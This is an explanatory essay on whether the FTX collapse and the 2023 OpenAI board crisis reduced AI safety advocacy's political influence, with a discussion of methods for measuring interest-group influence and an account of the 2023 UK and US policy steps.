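# Did Reputational Damage Reduce the Political Influence of AI Safety?

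## What were the scandals, and why might they have hurt AI safety?

AI safety, as a political cause, is advocacy for public policy to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Much of its early money and many of its early people came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Two scandals damaged EA's reputation within about a year. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been the public face of EA, went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days OpenAI agreed to take him back. Many commentators blamed EA for that episode too. People who follow AI policy still disagree about whether the scandals reduced AI safety's political influence.

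### Effective altruism and AI safety

EA goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Forlini (2026) explains in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the aim was to calculate which causes did the most good per dollar. Early favourites included insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. The movement also encouraged "earning to give", which meant taking a very well-paid job and donating the money, because a young person might do more good that way than by working for a charity.

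Ord and MacAskill later urged the movement to give future people as much weight as living ones. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, explains how this led the movement to AI. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so by this reasoning almost nothing could do more good than preventing an event that kills everyone. Pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI therefore became higher priorities.

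Kahn also warns newcomers about the term "AI safety", which researchers generally use for efforts to stop a very powerful future system from destroying humanity. A different camp, "AI ethics", deals with problems like racist or sexist software, and the two camps were already on bad terms in 2022. Some of AI safety's sharpest critics came from the ethics camp, and their objections were unrelated to either scandal.

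EA is broader than AI safety. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says so in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and adds that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. Olvera argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement, with its own recruitment routes and many members who joined because they worry about AI. But EA and AI safety(still) overlapped heavily in 2022 and 2023.

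The main link was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

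Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks. According to Bordelon, it gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million more in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's founding director, and in September 2023 he became a trustee at Anthropic, an AI company started by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was married to Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Horizon replied that it pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy denied that it or its grantees acted for financial gain.

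In 2023, a senator's office that wanted advice on catastrophic AI risk could easily end up talking to someone whose salary, or whose employer's grant, came from a single EA-aligned funder. Damage to EA's reputation could therefore spread to AI safety.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to take up earning to give. According to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted in November 2022, he told MacAskill over lunch as a student that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by making a fortune and donating most of it. Bankman-Fried went into finance, co-founded FTX in 2019 and at one point had an estimated fortune of more than $22 billion.

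In November 2022 CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news outlet, described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, according to Roca News' *The Man Tasked with Saving AI*. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

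Bankman-Fried funded long-term causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund launched in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it said it had awarded $160 million. In the week of the bankruptcy, the fund's leaders, including MacAskill, resigned and said it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

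*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites the usual figure for AI safety's losses, a New York Times count that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million bought a stake in Anthropic, a company that builds AI models, and was not a grant to people lobbying for regulation. That leaves roughly $30 million for the other organisations, which is also the sum the Future Fund had reportedly earmarked for AI safety.

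The fund's own accounts suggest a similar scale. In June 2022, the FTX Future Fund listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million, or about 15% of the total. The fund had put $34 million into effective altruism itself. The AI money was not mainly political. It included $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematics professor and collaborators to work on alignment theory, and up to $490,000 for a summer programme teaching students about machine learning.

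The Times could not establish how much of the promised grant money had reached recipients before the collapse, and those who had received it had reason to fear having to return it. During Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that FTX was seeking to recover $6.5 million given to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

The larger loss was in expected donations. The Times thought the collapse might have cost EA causes billions, and AI safety could have hoped for a good share. But that money was never certain. A month before the collapse, Bankman-Fried had told the Times that he was not "liquid enough" to set up an endowment.

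### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity controlled the business. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that this board had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Nearly all the company's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer. On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire him.

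The case against EA rested on who the directors were. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that three of the board's six members had deep EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was director of strategy at CSET. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's most important institutions. Adam D'Angelo's connection looks weaker, though he had voiced similar concerns about AI. He had been Moskovitz's colleague at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. OpenAI had told a journalist two months earlier that none of its directors were effective altruists.

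The board explained so little that others speculated about its reasons. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that one leading theory was that the directors feared Altman was moving too quickly. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down), the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. Roberts (2023), who quotes him in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, admitted that it was hard to know what part EA had played, but thought it a safe bet that the movement would become less popular as a result.

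Later evidence mostly supports the board's original account. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A committee of the new board had hired the firm, which might be a reason to discount its findings, but the directors who voted to fire Altman have given much the same account. In a joint reply carried in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN* (2024), Toner and McCauley referred to "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight".

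Both sides of that story came up again in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman and later regretted his role. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he confirmed that he had been considering action against Altman for at least a year before the vote.

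Still, AI safety played some part in the quarrel. In Fortune (2024), Toner recalled that the conflict became a crisis after she co-published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to force her off the board. Her complaint was about the lying, but it takes some care to separate that from the subject of the paper. The "coup" version of events had also been circulating for four months before WilmerHale's findings came out.

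### Money, trust and a label

A scandal can damage a cause by taking away its money, making people trust it less, or giving its opponents a label to use against it.

A group whose grant falls through immediately hires fewer people or closes a project. Other donors can make up the difference, and AI safety still had a large one, Open Philanthropy, but the remaining funders may also become more cautious about publicity.

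Loss of trust is harder to see, because a congressional aide who decides that people from EA are dishonest or have poor judgement may simply stop asking for their advice. FTX raised doubts about honesty, and MacAskill himself wrote that if the goodwill his ideas had earned for Bankman-Fried "laundered fraud, I am ashamed". In the OpenAI affair, the board's competence came into question because it apparently acted without consulting lawyers or communications staff. Distrust can also discourage people from joining or staying in the movement. Kahn feared that disillusionment with EA would put talented students off the field, and according to a hostile commentary in Pirate Wires, the scandals prompted many effective altruists to renounce the name, though the ideas endured.

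An opponent can label a proposal as EA so that listeners will dismiss it without looking at what it contains. The label works even on people who may never have had an opinion about EA. It has to be applied by someone with a motive, which can happen years after the scandal. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) linked Anthropic to Bankman-Fried on the conservative site HotAir almost four years after FTX failed.

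Attacks on EA do not have to mention the scandals. In September 2026, the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." A White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", mocking its interest in animal welfare. EA's unusual ideas, wealthy donors and mostly left-leaning membership would have given opponents something to criticize even if FTX had not collapsed. So an attack on EA is, by itself, weak evidence that either scandal did political harm.

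### The rival claims

One view is that the scandals reduced AI safety's access and credibility. Four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn wrote that AI safety research might well suffer if EA fell into disrepute. A year later Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a major donor to EA-linked groups, told Semafor that the OpenAI crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He also cited a prediction market result indicating that the episode was bad for AI risk. Kahn was thinking of research money and recruits, and Tallinn of how companies govern themselves. The political version of this view is that the scandals also hurt AI safety's standing with lawmakers and officials.

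Others hold that influence grew despite the scandals. In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* said that AI safety had entered the political mainstream, and linked its new visibility in Washington to the release of more capable models. The Center is an advocate with an interest in saying so, but some critics of the movement also describe it as powerful. Only eleven months after FTX collapsed, Bordelon's headline described the network as taking over Washington, and AI safety made real policy gains during that period. Rao (2026), a blogger who long regarded the EA and rationalist world as harmless, writes in *EA Safety* that it is now too consequential to ignore. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* relays a Financial Times report of record funding, which suggests that EA has recovered financially but does not necessarily mean that the AI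 safety lobby has become more persuasive.

A third possibility is that AI safety did lose influence, but for reasons that would have applied even if FTX had stayed solvent and Altman had never been fired. The obvious candidates are a change of government, industry lobbying and rivalry with China. Writers more often imply this explanation than argue for it. Forlini, for instance, traces the Trump administration's resistance to AI regulation to fear of ceding ground to China and concern that a slowdown could sink the stock market, neither of which depends on Bankman-Fried's reputation.

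The last claim is that the damage was delayed, because EA's bad reputation did little harm until an administration hostile to regulation had a use for it. Forlini comes closest to this claim, describing attacks on EA as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to legislation, but doesn't say that the tactic has worked. Someone who thinks the losses had other causes could also accept that description. The disagreement is over whether the attacks of 2026 would have carried less weight if FTX had not collapsed and OpenAI's board had not fired Altman.

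## How can anyone tell whether a damaged reputation cost political influence?

Political scientists usually define influence by its effect on decisions. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) describes it as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, and *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre 2008) defines it as control over political outcomes. By this definition, a scandal reduces a group's influence only if decisions end up further from what the group wants than they would have without the scandal. Bad press alone doesn't count as a loss of influence, and neither does losing a vote the group would have lost anyway.

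Nobody can observe the counterfactual, a world in which FTX stayed solvent. The scandals could have reduced AI safety's influence even if that influence grew after 2022, because it might have grown more without them. AI safety could also have lost influence for unrelated reasons. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore can't show whether the scandals did damage.

### Five ways to measure influence

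Access is the easiest to count. It means being able to meet, advise or work for people who make policy, as the Horizon fellows in congressional offices do. But a group can have access without changing policy. In *Inclusion without Influence?*, Dür and De Bièvre (2007) studied campaign groups on development, human rights and the environment that had begun taking part in EU trade policy. From a survey and two case studies, they concluded that the groups did not influence the outcomes, because the groups could neither threaten nor improve a politician's chances of keeping office. Access is also only one route to influence. Groups can help choose who holds office or win over the public, and companies can threaten to invest elsewhere.

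Some influence comes earlier, when officials decide which problems to take up. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. A researcher who sees a law pass with hardly any lobbying might conclude that interest groups had no effect, even if they had shaped the proposal before anyone published it. Hearings, speeches and draft bills give some idea of what is on the agenda, but they don't show who put it there. A topic can also get a lot of attention without any law following.

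Preference attainment is how far a policy outcome matches what a group asked for, whatever caused the match. The simplest version counts the share of a group's requests that a government granted. A finer version, which Dür also describes, places every position on a scale and calculates how far the government moved:

Movement towards the group = |ideal − starting position| − |ideal − final position|

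Suppose a group wants companies to wait 90 days before releasing a new AI model. A ministry first proposes 10 days and settles on 40, which narrows the gap between them from 80 days to 50. This measure, called preference attainment, can pick up the results of secret lobbying, but it gives the same score if the ministry moved because voters wanted it to. It also depends on knowing what the group really wants. Dür and De Bièvre warn that groups exaggerate their demands when they bargain. A group that feels discredited might instead request only what it expects to get, in which case its preference attainment could rise while its influence fell.

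Researchers can also ask insiders which groups are influential. This is easy to do, and the answers can cover every route to influence, but they are opinions. Dür reports that campaign groups complain about the power of business over EU trade policy, while business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) compared actual results with one insider ranking, Fortune magazine's "Power 25", which was based on a survey of legislators, congressional staff, White House aides and lobbyists. The number of Power 25 organisations on a side had almost no correlation with that side's success (−0.03 after two years and −0.02 after four).

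Insider opinion is especially unreliable after a scandal, because insiders have read the same news as everyone else and may assume that AI safety lost influence because EA is in disgrace. Opponents have a reason to overstate AI safety's influence, since making a group sound all-powerful can provoke a backlash against it.

The last method, process tracing, follows one decision step by step, from what a group wanted and whom it reached to how officials responded and what they finally did. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty that revived European integration. Cowles argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the treaty. Her evidence was that the group had access to the key decision-makers, its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and the timing fitted.

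Process tracing is the best of the five for ruling out rival explanations of a particular decision. But when evidence is missing, for example because the important conversation happened in private, a researcher may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Interviews only partly fill the gap, because lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to claim independence. People also reinterpret the past in light of what they learned later. An aide who explains in 2026 why an office stopped consulting someone in 2023 has heard three more years of argument about EA, and might blame the scandal because it is a convenient excuse.

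Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, and recommends combining them. That seems right for AI safety too, although it doesn't settle what to conclude when the two methods disagree.

### How often advocates lose anyway

Most attempts to change policy fail even without a scandal. Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues in US federal politics between 1999 and 2002. They chose the issues at random, giving more heavily lobbied issues a greater chance of selection. Policy was unchanged on 68 of the issues after two years and on 58 after four. A run of failed AI safety bills is therefore roughly what one would expect even for a cause with an undamaged reputation.

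Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, partly because well-funded campaigns tend to attract well-funded opponents. This makes it harder to infer lost votes from the loss of FTX's donations, though a group that closes for lack of money can't lobby at all.

The White House's position mattered far more. A side defending existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. A side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting at least some of it within two years, falling to 6% if the administration was defending existing policy. The 2000 election, which replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, changed the course of 17 of the 87 issues that were still active. It affected nine of the 21 strongly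 partisan issues but only one of the 38 nonpartisan ones.

These figures are more than twenty years old and come mostly from issues before Congress, so they are only a rough guide to AI policy. But they suggest that a change of president can produce large losses for an advocate whose reputation has not changed.

### From scandal to decision

Distrust reduced AI safety's political influence only if a decision-maker heard of a scandal, connected it to AI safety, trusted AI safety advocates less, and decided something differently as a result.

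A scandal can be widely known and still change few decisions. In a hypothetical group of 100 officials, if 90 have heard that FTX collapsed and 40% of those connect it to AI safety, 36 officials make the connection. If half of the 36 trust the advocates less as a result, and a fifth of those 18 change a decision, fewer than four officials act differently. That may not matter unless one of them chairs the committee that decides whether a bill gets a vote.

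Legislators could easily have heard of FTX without connecting it to AI safety, since they could follow the whole of Bankman-Fried's trial as a story about cryptocurrency. Even an official who made the connection might not have trusted a particular adviser less, because someone who has worked with a Horizon fellow for a year has better evidence about that fellow than news about Bankman-Fried.

The last step, from distrust to lost influence, is the hardest to establish. A senator who thinks effective altruists are foolish may still vote for their bill because constituents want it, or vote against it because the party opposes it. So a quotation from an official who finds EA embarrassing is good evidence of distrust, but it does little to show that the distrust reduced EA's influence.

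A damaged reputation can also reduce political influence without this chain, because funders who dislike publicity may pull back or opponents may use EA as a label to discredit people. Blaming the scandals for the label's effect requires evidence that they made it more damaging than it would have been anyway.

### Four tests

If reputation caused AI safety's losses, the losses should form a pattern in timing, place, audience and specificity.

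If the scandals reduced political influence, the losses should follow them. But FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so either could explain a change at the end of 2022. An official can stop returning calls within a week, whereas ten of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied showed no policy change after two years and significant change after four. Lost access should therefore have been visible within months of each scandal, even if legislative defeats came years later. A loss at any date could seem to confirm a theory of delayed damage, so anyone who proposes one needs a reason for the delay, such as opponents who only later had a use for the label, and evidence that the label then changed decisions.

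If reputational damage caused the losses, AI safety should also have lost more influence where EA is well known, such as in Washington or San Francisco, than in a capital where few officials had heard of the movement. But San Francisco is also home to leading AI companies, which have their own reasons to fight regulation there. Industry lobbying and reputational damage would therefore explain a bad result in California equally well, unless the details of the decision favour one explanation.

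The audience test compares people within the same place. If the damaged reputation reduced support for AI safety, legislators who know that EA money funds it should have become less favourable towards it than colleagues who don't. The test compares changes in attitude because people who know who funds AI safety probably follow AI policy closely and may have had firm views before 2022. An experiment could avoid this problem by showing everyone the same proposal and telling a random half that effective altruists support it. That would measure distrust fairly cleanly, but legislators may not vote the way they answer a survey.

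If the scandals reduced political influence, EA-linked groups should have lost more of it than other safety groups that wanted the same policies. This specificity test is the most useful one against political explanations, because a government that dislikes regulation will usually reject a proposal whoever brings it. But it can mislead in two ways. If the stigma spread to everyone who worried about catastrophic risk, both kinds of group would have lost influence and the test would show no gap. If other safety groups took over the meetings that EA-linked groups lost, the test would show a large gap even though AI safety as a whole had about as much influence as before.

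### A worked example

Economists can quantify the place test with a standard method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change over the same period in a group that it didn't. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with US states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The estimated effect of the expansion on insurance coverage is the change in coverage in those states minus the change in states that did not expand Medicaid.

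In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, officials in country A know EA well, and officials in country B have barely heard of it. In each country, a coalition of AI safety groups makes ten requests of the government before a scandal and ten after it.

| | Granted before | Granted after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (EA well known) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | −30 points |
| Country B (EA little known) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | −10 points |

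Estimated effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

= (30 − 60) − (40 − 50) = −20 percentage points

Something other than the scandal, perhaps a recession, lowered the share of the coalition's requests that country B granted by 10 points, and presumably would have done the same in country A. In that case, country A would have granted 50% of the requests without the scandal. It granted 30%, so the scandal reduced the share by 20 points.

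Everything rests on the assumption that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the scandal. Roth and colleagues call this parallel trends and write it as:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

Here E means the average, Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are the outcomes before and after in a world without the event, D = 1 marks the group the event affected, and D = 0 marks the comparison group. The countries can start at different levels, as A and B do, but without the event their outcomes would have to change by the same amount.

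A change of government in country A is just such a reason. Suppose that between the two periods voters there elect a government opposed to regulation, which would have refused two more of the requests whatever the coalition's reputation. Without the scandal, country A would then have gone from six granted requests to three, losing one to the recession and two to the election. That is exactly what happened, so the scandal had no effect. But the formula still gives −20, because what it really calculates is:

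Estimate = true effect + (A's change without the scandal − B's change without the scandal)

= 0 + (−30 − (−10)) = −20 percentage points

The election is a confounder, another cause at the same time that could produce the effect credited to reputation. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) notes that some writers list "common shocks" as a separate condition, which requires other events to affect both groups alike. An election in only one of the countries being compared violates that condition. An election could also hide real damage to influence if the new government favoured regulation.

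Comparing EA-linked safety groups with other safety groups in country A can partly separate the effect of a damaged reputation from the effect of a new government, since both kinds of group face the same government. A second comparison is with campaigners for unrelated regulation, such as privacy or clean air. If they lost as much influence as the safety groups, the new government is more likely to be the cause.

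The method also assumes that the scandal didn't affect country B, but FTX was world news. If it made officials in B less favourable towards AI safety too, part of B's 10-point fall was damage, and the method would understate the harm in A. Researchers often check whether two groups followed parallel trends before the event, but Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss real differences. AI safety also has little earlier history to check, since CSET opened in 2019 and Horizon only in 2022.

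### Too few decisions

Even if nothing else had changed in either country, the estimate of −20 would be very imprecise. Each request counts for 10 points, so if country A had granted two more after the scandal, the estimate would have been zero. If the 40 decisions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 60 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 80 points to a gain of 40. Reducing the margin to 20 points would take about 90 decisions in each period in each country, or 360 in total. Probably no two governments have made that many separate decisions about catastrophic AI risk.

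Real decisions aren't independent either, because one election or one committee chair can settle several at once. *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data* (Donald and Lang, 2007) shows that the standard statistical approximations work poorly when the number of groups is small, and two countries are the fewest a comparison can have. More decisions from country A would not help separate the scandal's effect from the effect of anything else that happened only there.

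Even studies with more cases than AI policy can offer can give unclear answers. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy changed on 50% of 44 nonpartisan issues and 29% of 31 somewhat partisan ones, but this 21-point difference was not statistically significant.

A few dozen decisions could be enough to detect a collapse in influence, such as every office in a capital refusing to meet EA-linked groups, but they are too few to reliably distinguish a moderate loss from none. This weakens claims that the scandals did no harm as much as claims that they did.

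### Influence that prevents something

A group that fails to get what it wants may still have prevented something worse. Suppose a legislature plans to abolish all safety testing of AI models but, after heavy lobbying by safety groups, abolishes only half of it. The groups did not get what they asked for, but they were highly influential, because without them all the testing would have been abolished. If they had blocked the plan completely, the law would have stayed the same, as it would after a successful defence against preemption (a federal rule that overrides state laws).

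Groups sometimes have influence without any visible conflict. Dür suggests that the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react when it plans agricultural reforms. Those lobbies may have little need to lobby openly because officials already take them seriously.

Reputational damage can be just as hard to see. A legislator might drop a bill before introducing it because the experts behind it have become an embarrassment, and no voting record would show that decision. Of the 98 issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied, 47 never reached a floor vote in the House or Senate.

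The best evidence in such cases is usually early drafts, private vote counts and the accounts of people who knew what a sponsor had planned. A researcher then has to state what would have happened without the reputational damage, and why. Dür and De Bièvre acknowledge that spelling out the mechanism makes it harder to generalise from one case to others. This is a minor drawback here because there are so few decisions about AI safety to generalise from.

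## Did AI safety gain or lose ground in the year after FTX collapsed?

AI safety gained ground. Between FTX's bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government body to test advanced AI models for dangers, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk, and President Biden ordered companies to report on the largest models they trained. The last of these gains came two weeks before the firing, so they are evidence only about the effect of FTX's collapse. They are also weaker evidence of that effect than they seem, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy and governments suddenly wanted advice about AI.

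### The open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn helped to found, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. It also asked policymakers for measures including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters, and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

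No lab paused, and no government made one do so.

The Center for AI Safety asked for much less in a one-sentence statement published on 30 May, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). The statement named no law or regulator, so politicians could agree with it without committing to a policy. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reports that Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, repeated the sentence almost word for word in a speech on 26 October.

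The Center had also received the $6.5 million that FTX was later trying to recover, but three rival chief executives still signed its statement within seven months of the collapse. If the collapse had led people to start avoiding AI safety groups, this one should have suffered early. The executives may not have known about the money, but the British government made the Center an official partner that September, after newspapers had been writing about FTX's links to AI safety for ten months.

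### What governments agreed to

The pause letter is a fairly full list of what advocates wanted in 2023, so it gives a rough measure of preference attainment.

| Request in the pause letter | Position in mid-November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Six-month pause on systems beyond GPT-4 | No pause |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | Testing institutes in Britain and the US, with no power to block a model |
| Tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters | Compulsory reports to the US government above a threshold |
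| Independent auditing and certification | Voluntary government testing, agreed with nine companies |
| Watermarks to identify AI-generated content | US guidance promised |
| Legal liability for harm | No new law in either country |
| Public money for safety research | £100 million in Britain |

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the federal government and describe how it protected the model from theft and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

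The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. So the rule applied to the next generation of models, and it didn't require companies to get permission to train or release them.

The order covered much more than catastrophic risk. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in the summit negotiations, told MPs on 8 November that it went "way beyond safety" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). It is unclear how far AI safety groups were responsible for the parts they liked. The Daily Beast's hostile article *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that RAND, which had Open Philanthropy funding, "heavily shaped" the order. Opponents have a motive to exaggerate, but if the claim is true, an EA-funded organisation had excellent access a year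 after FTX failed.

Britain's institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. On 2 November, the UK government announced that it would become permanent (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The day before, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo had announced an American institute at the summit. The American institute had about a tenth of the British one's budget, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) describes an American government unwilling to let Britain lead, so national rivalry, as well as advocacy, may have contributed to the US institute's creation.

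The British institute could test models only as far as the companies let it. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access". TIME reports that officials then asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. The government settled for testing through a chat interface, and the companies promised not to log what its testers typed. Officials privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake, because they needed the companies' goodwill.

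The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The governments attending, including China's, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to produce a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most eminent researchers. South Korea and France were to host further summits. On the second day, nine companies and a smaller group of governments agreed on testing new models for extreme risks before release. Clifford called this a "landmark agreement", but when an MP pressed him, he accepted that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

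Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he similarly calls the texts "relatively thin on detail", though he thinks the summit achieved something important. Advocates had won attention, information and testing, but nothing that could stop a company from building a dangerous model.

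### How Britain came to hold the summit

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street (Blewett, 2023, *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*). According to TIME, the meeting began with polite talk about the economy, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks of AI. He invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November.

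Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak wanted to know why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety did not publish its statement until six days later. Perhaps Sunak had seen it in advance, or the sources merged two conversations. If he was already inviting people on 24 May, the published statement cannot have given him the idea, though it could still have helped him justify it. The UK government's 7 June announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions the experts' warning of the previous week before it turns to Sunak's talks with G7 leaders and the labs.

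The same announcement also promotes Britain. It highlights an AI industry employing 50,000 people, says that leaving the EU lets the country act faster, and welcomes the software company Palantir's decision to put its European AI headquarters there. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?*, says Sunak wanted both to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure a political legacy. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought people should also take Sunak at his word that the subject mattered, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. Sunak could have held all of these motives without thinking well of effective altruism.

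Clifford gave MPs a more technical reason. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody, including the companies, could predict what those models would be able to do. Clifford was defending an event he had just helped to run, but his explanation fits the timing, and much of it would hold even if Bankman-Fried had never made any donations.

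Judging by their official biographies, the people closest to the decision did not come from EA organisations. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's AI adviser, led the work on both the summit and the institute, according to his Oxford Martin School profile, which lists earlier jobs in the education department and the Cabinet Office. Clifford ran a company that invests in start-up founders. Ian Hogarth, who took charge of the taskforce in June, was also a technology investor. Hogarth reported to the prime minister, as the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* had also recommended, so EA-linked groups were not the only ones pressing for the taskforce to have more power.

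EA links were much stronger among the technical experts. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, to its advisory board. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic with grants from several EA funders, was helping to plan its research. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, RAND and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks and grew out of Christiano's research centre. It had also hired researchers with experience at the Center for AI Safety and at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

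Sunak had announced the summit three months earlier, however. These experts could have influenced what the delegates discussed, and the taskforce's work did open the roundtables at Bletchley. But their appointments are poor evidence that EA caused the summit. The clearest sign of influence before June is the access that the three chief executives had, and of their companies, only Anthropic had close ties to EA.

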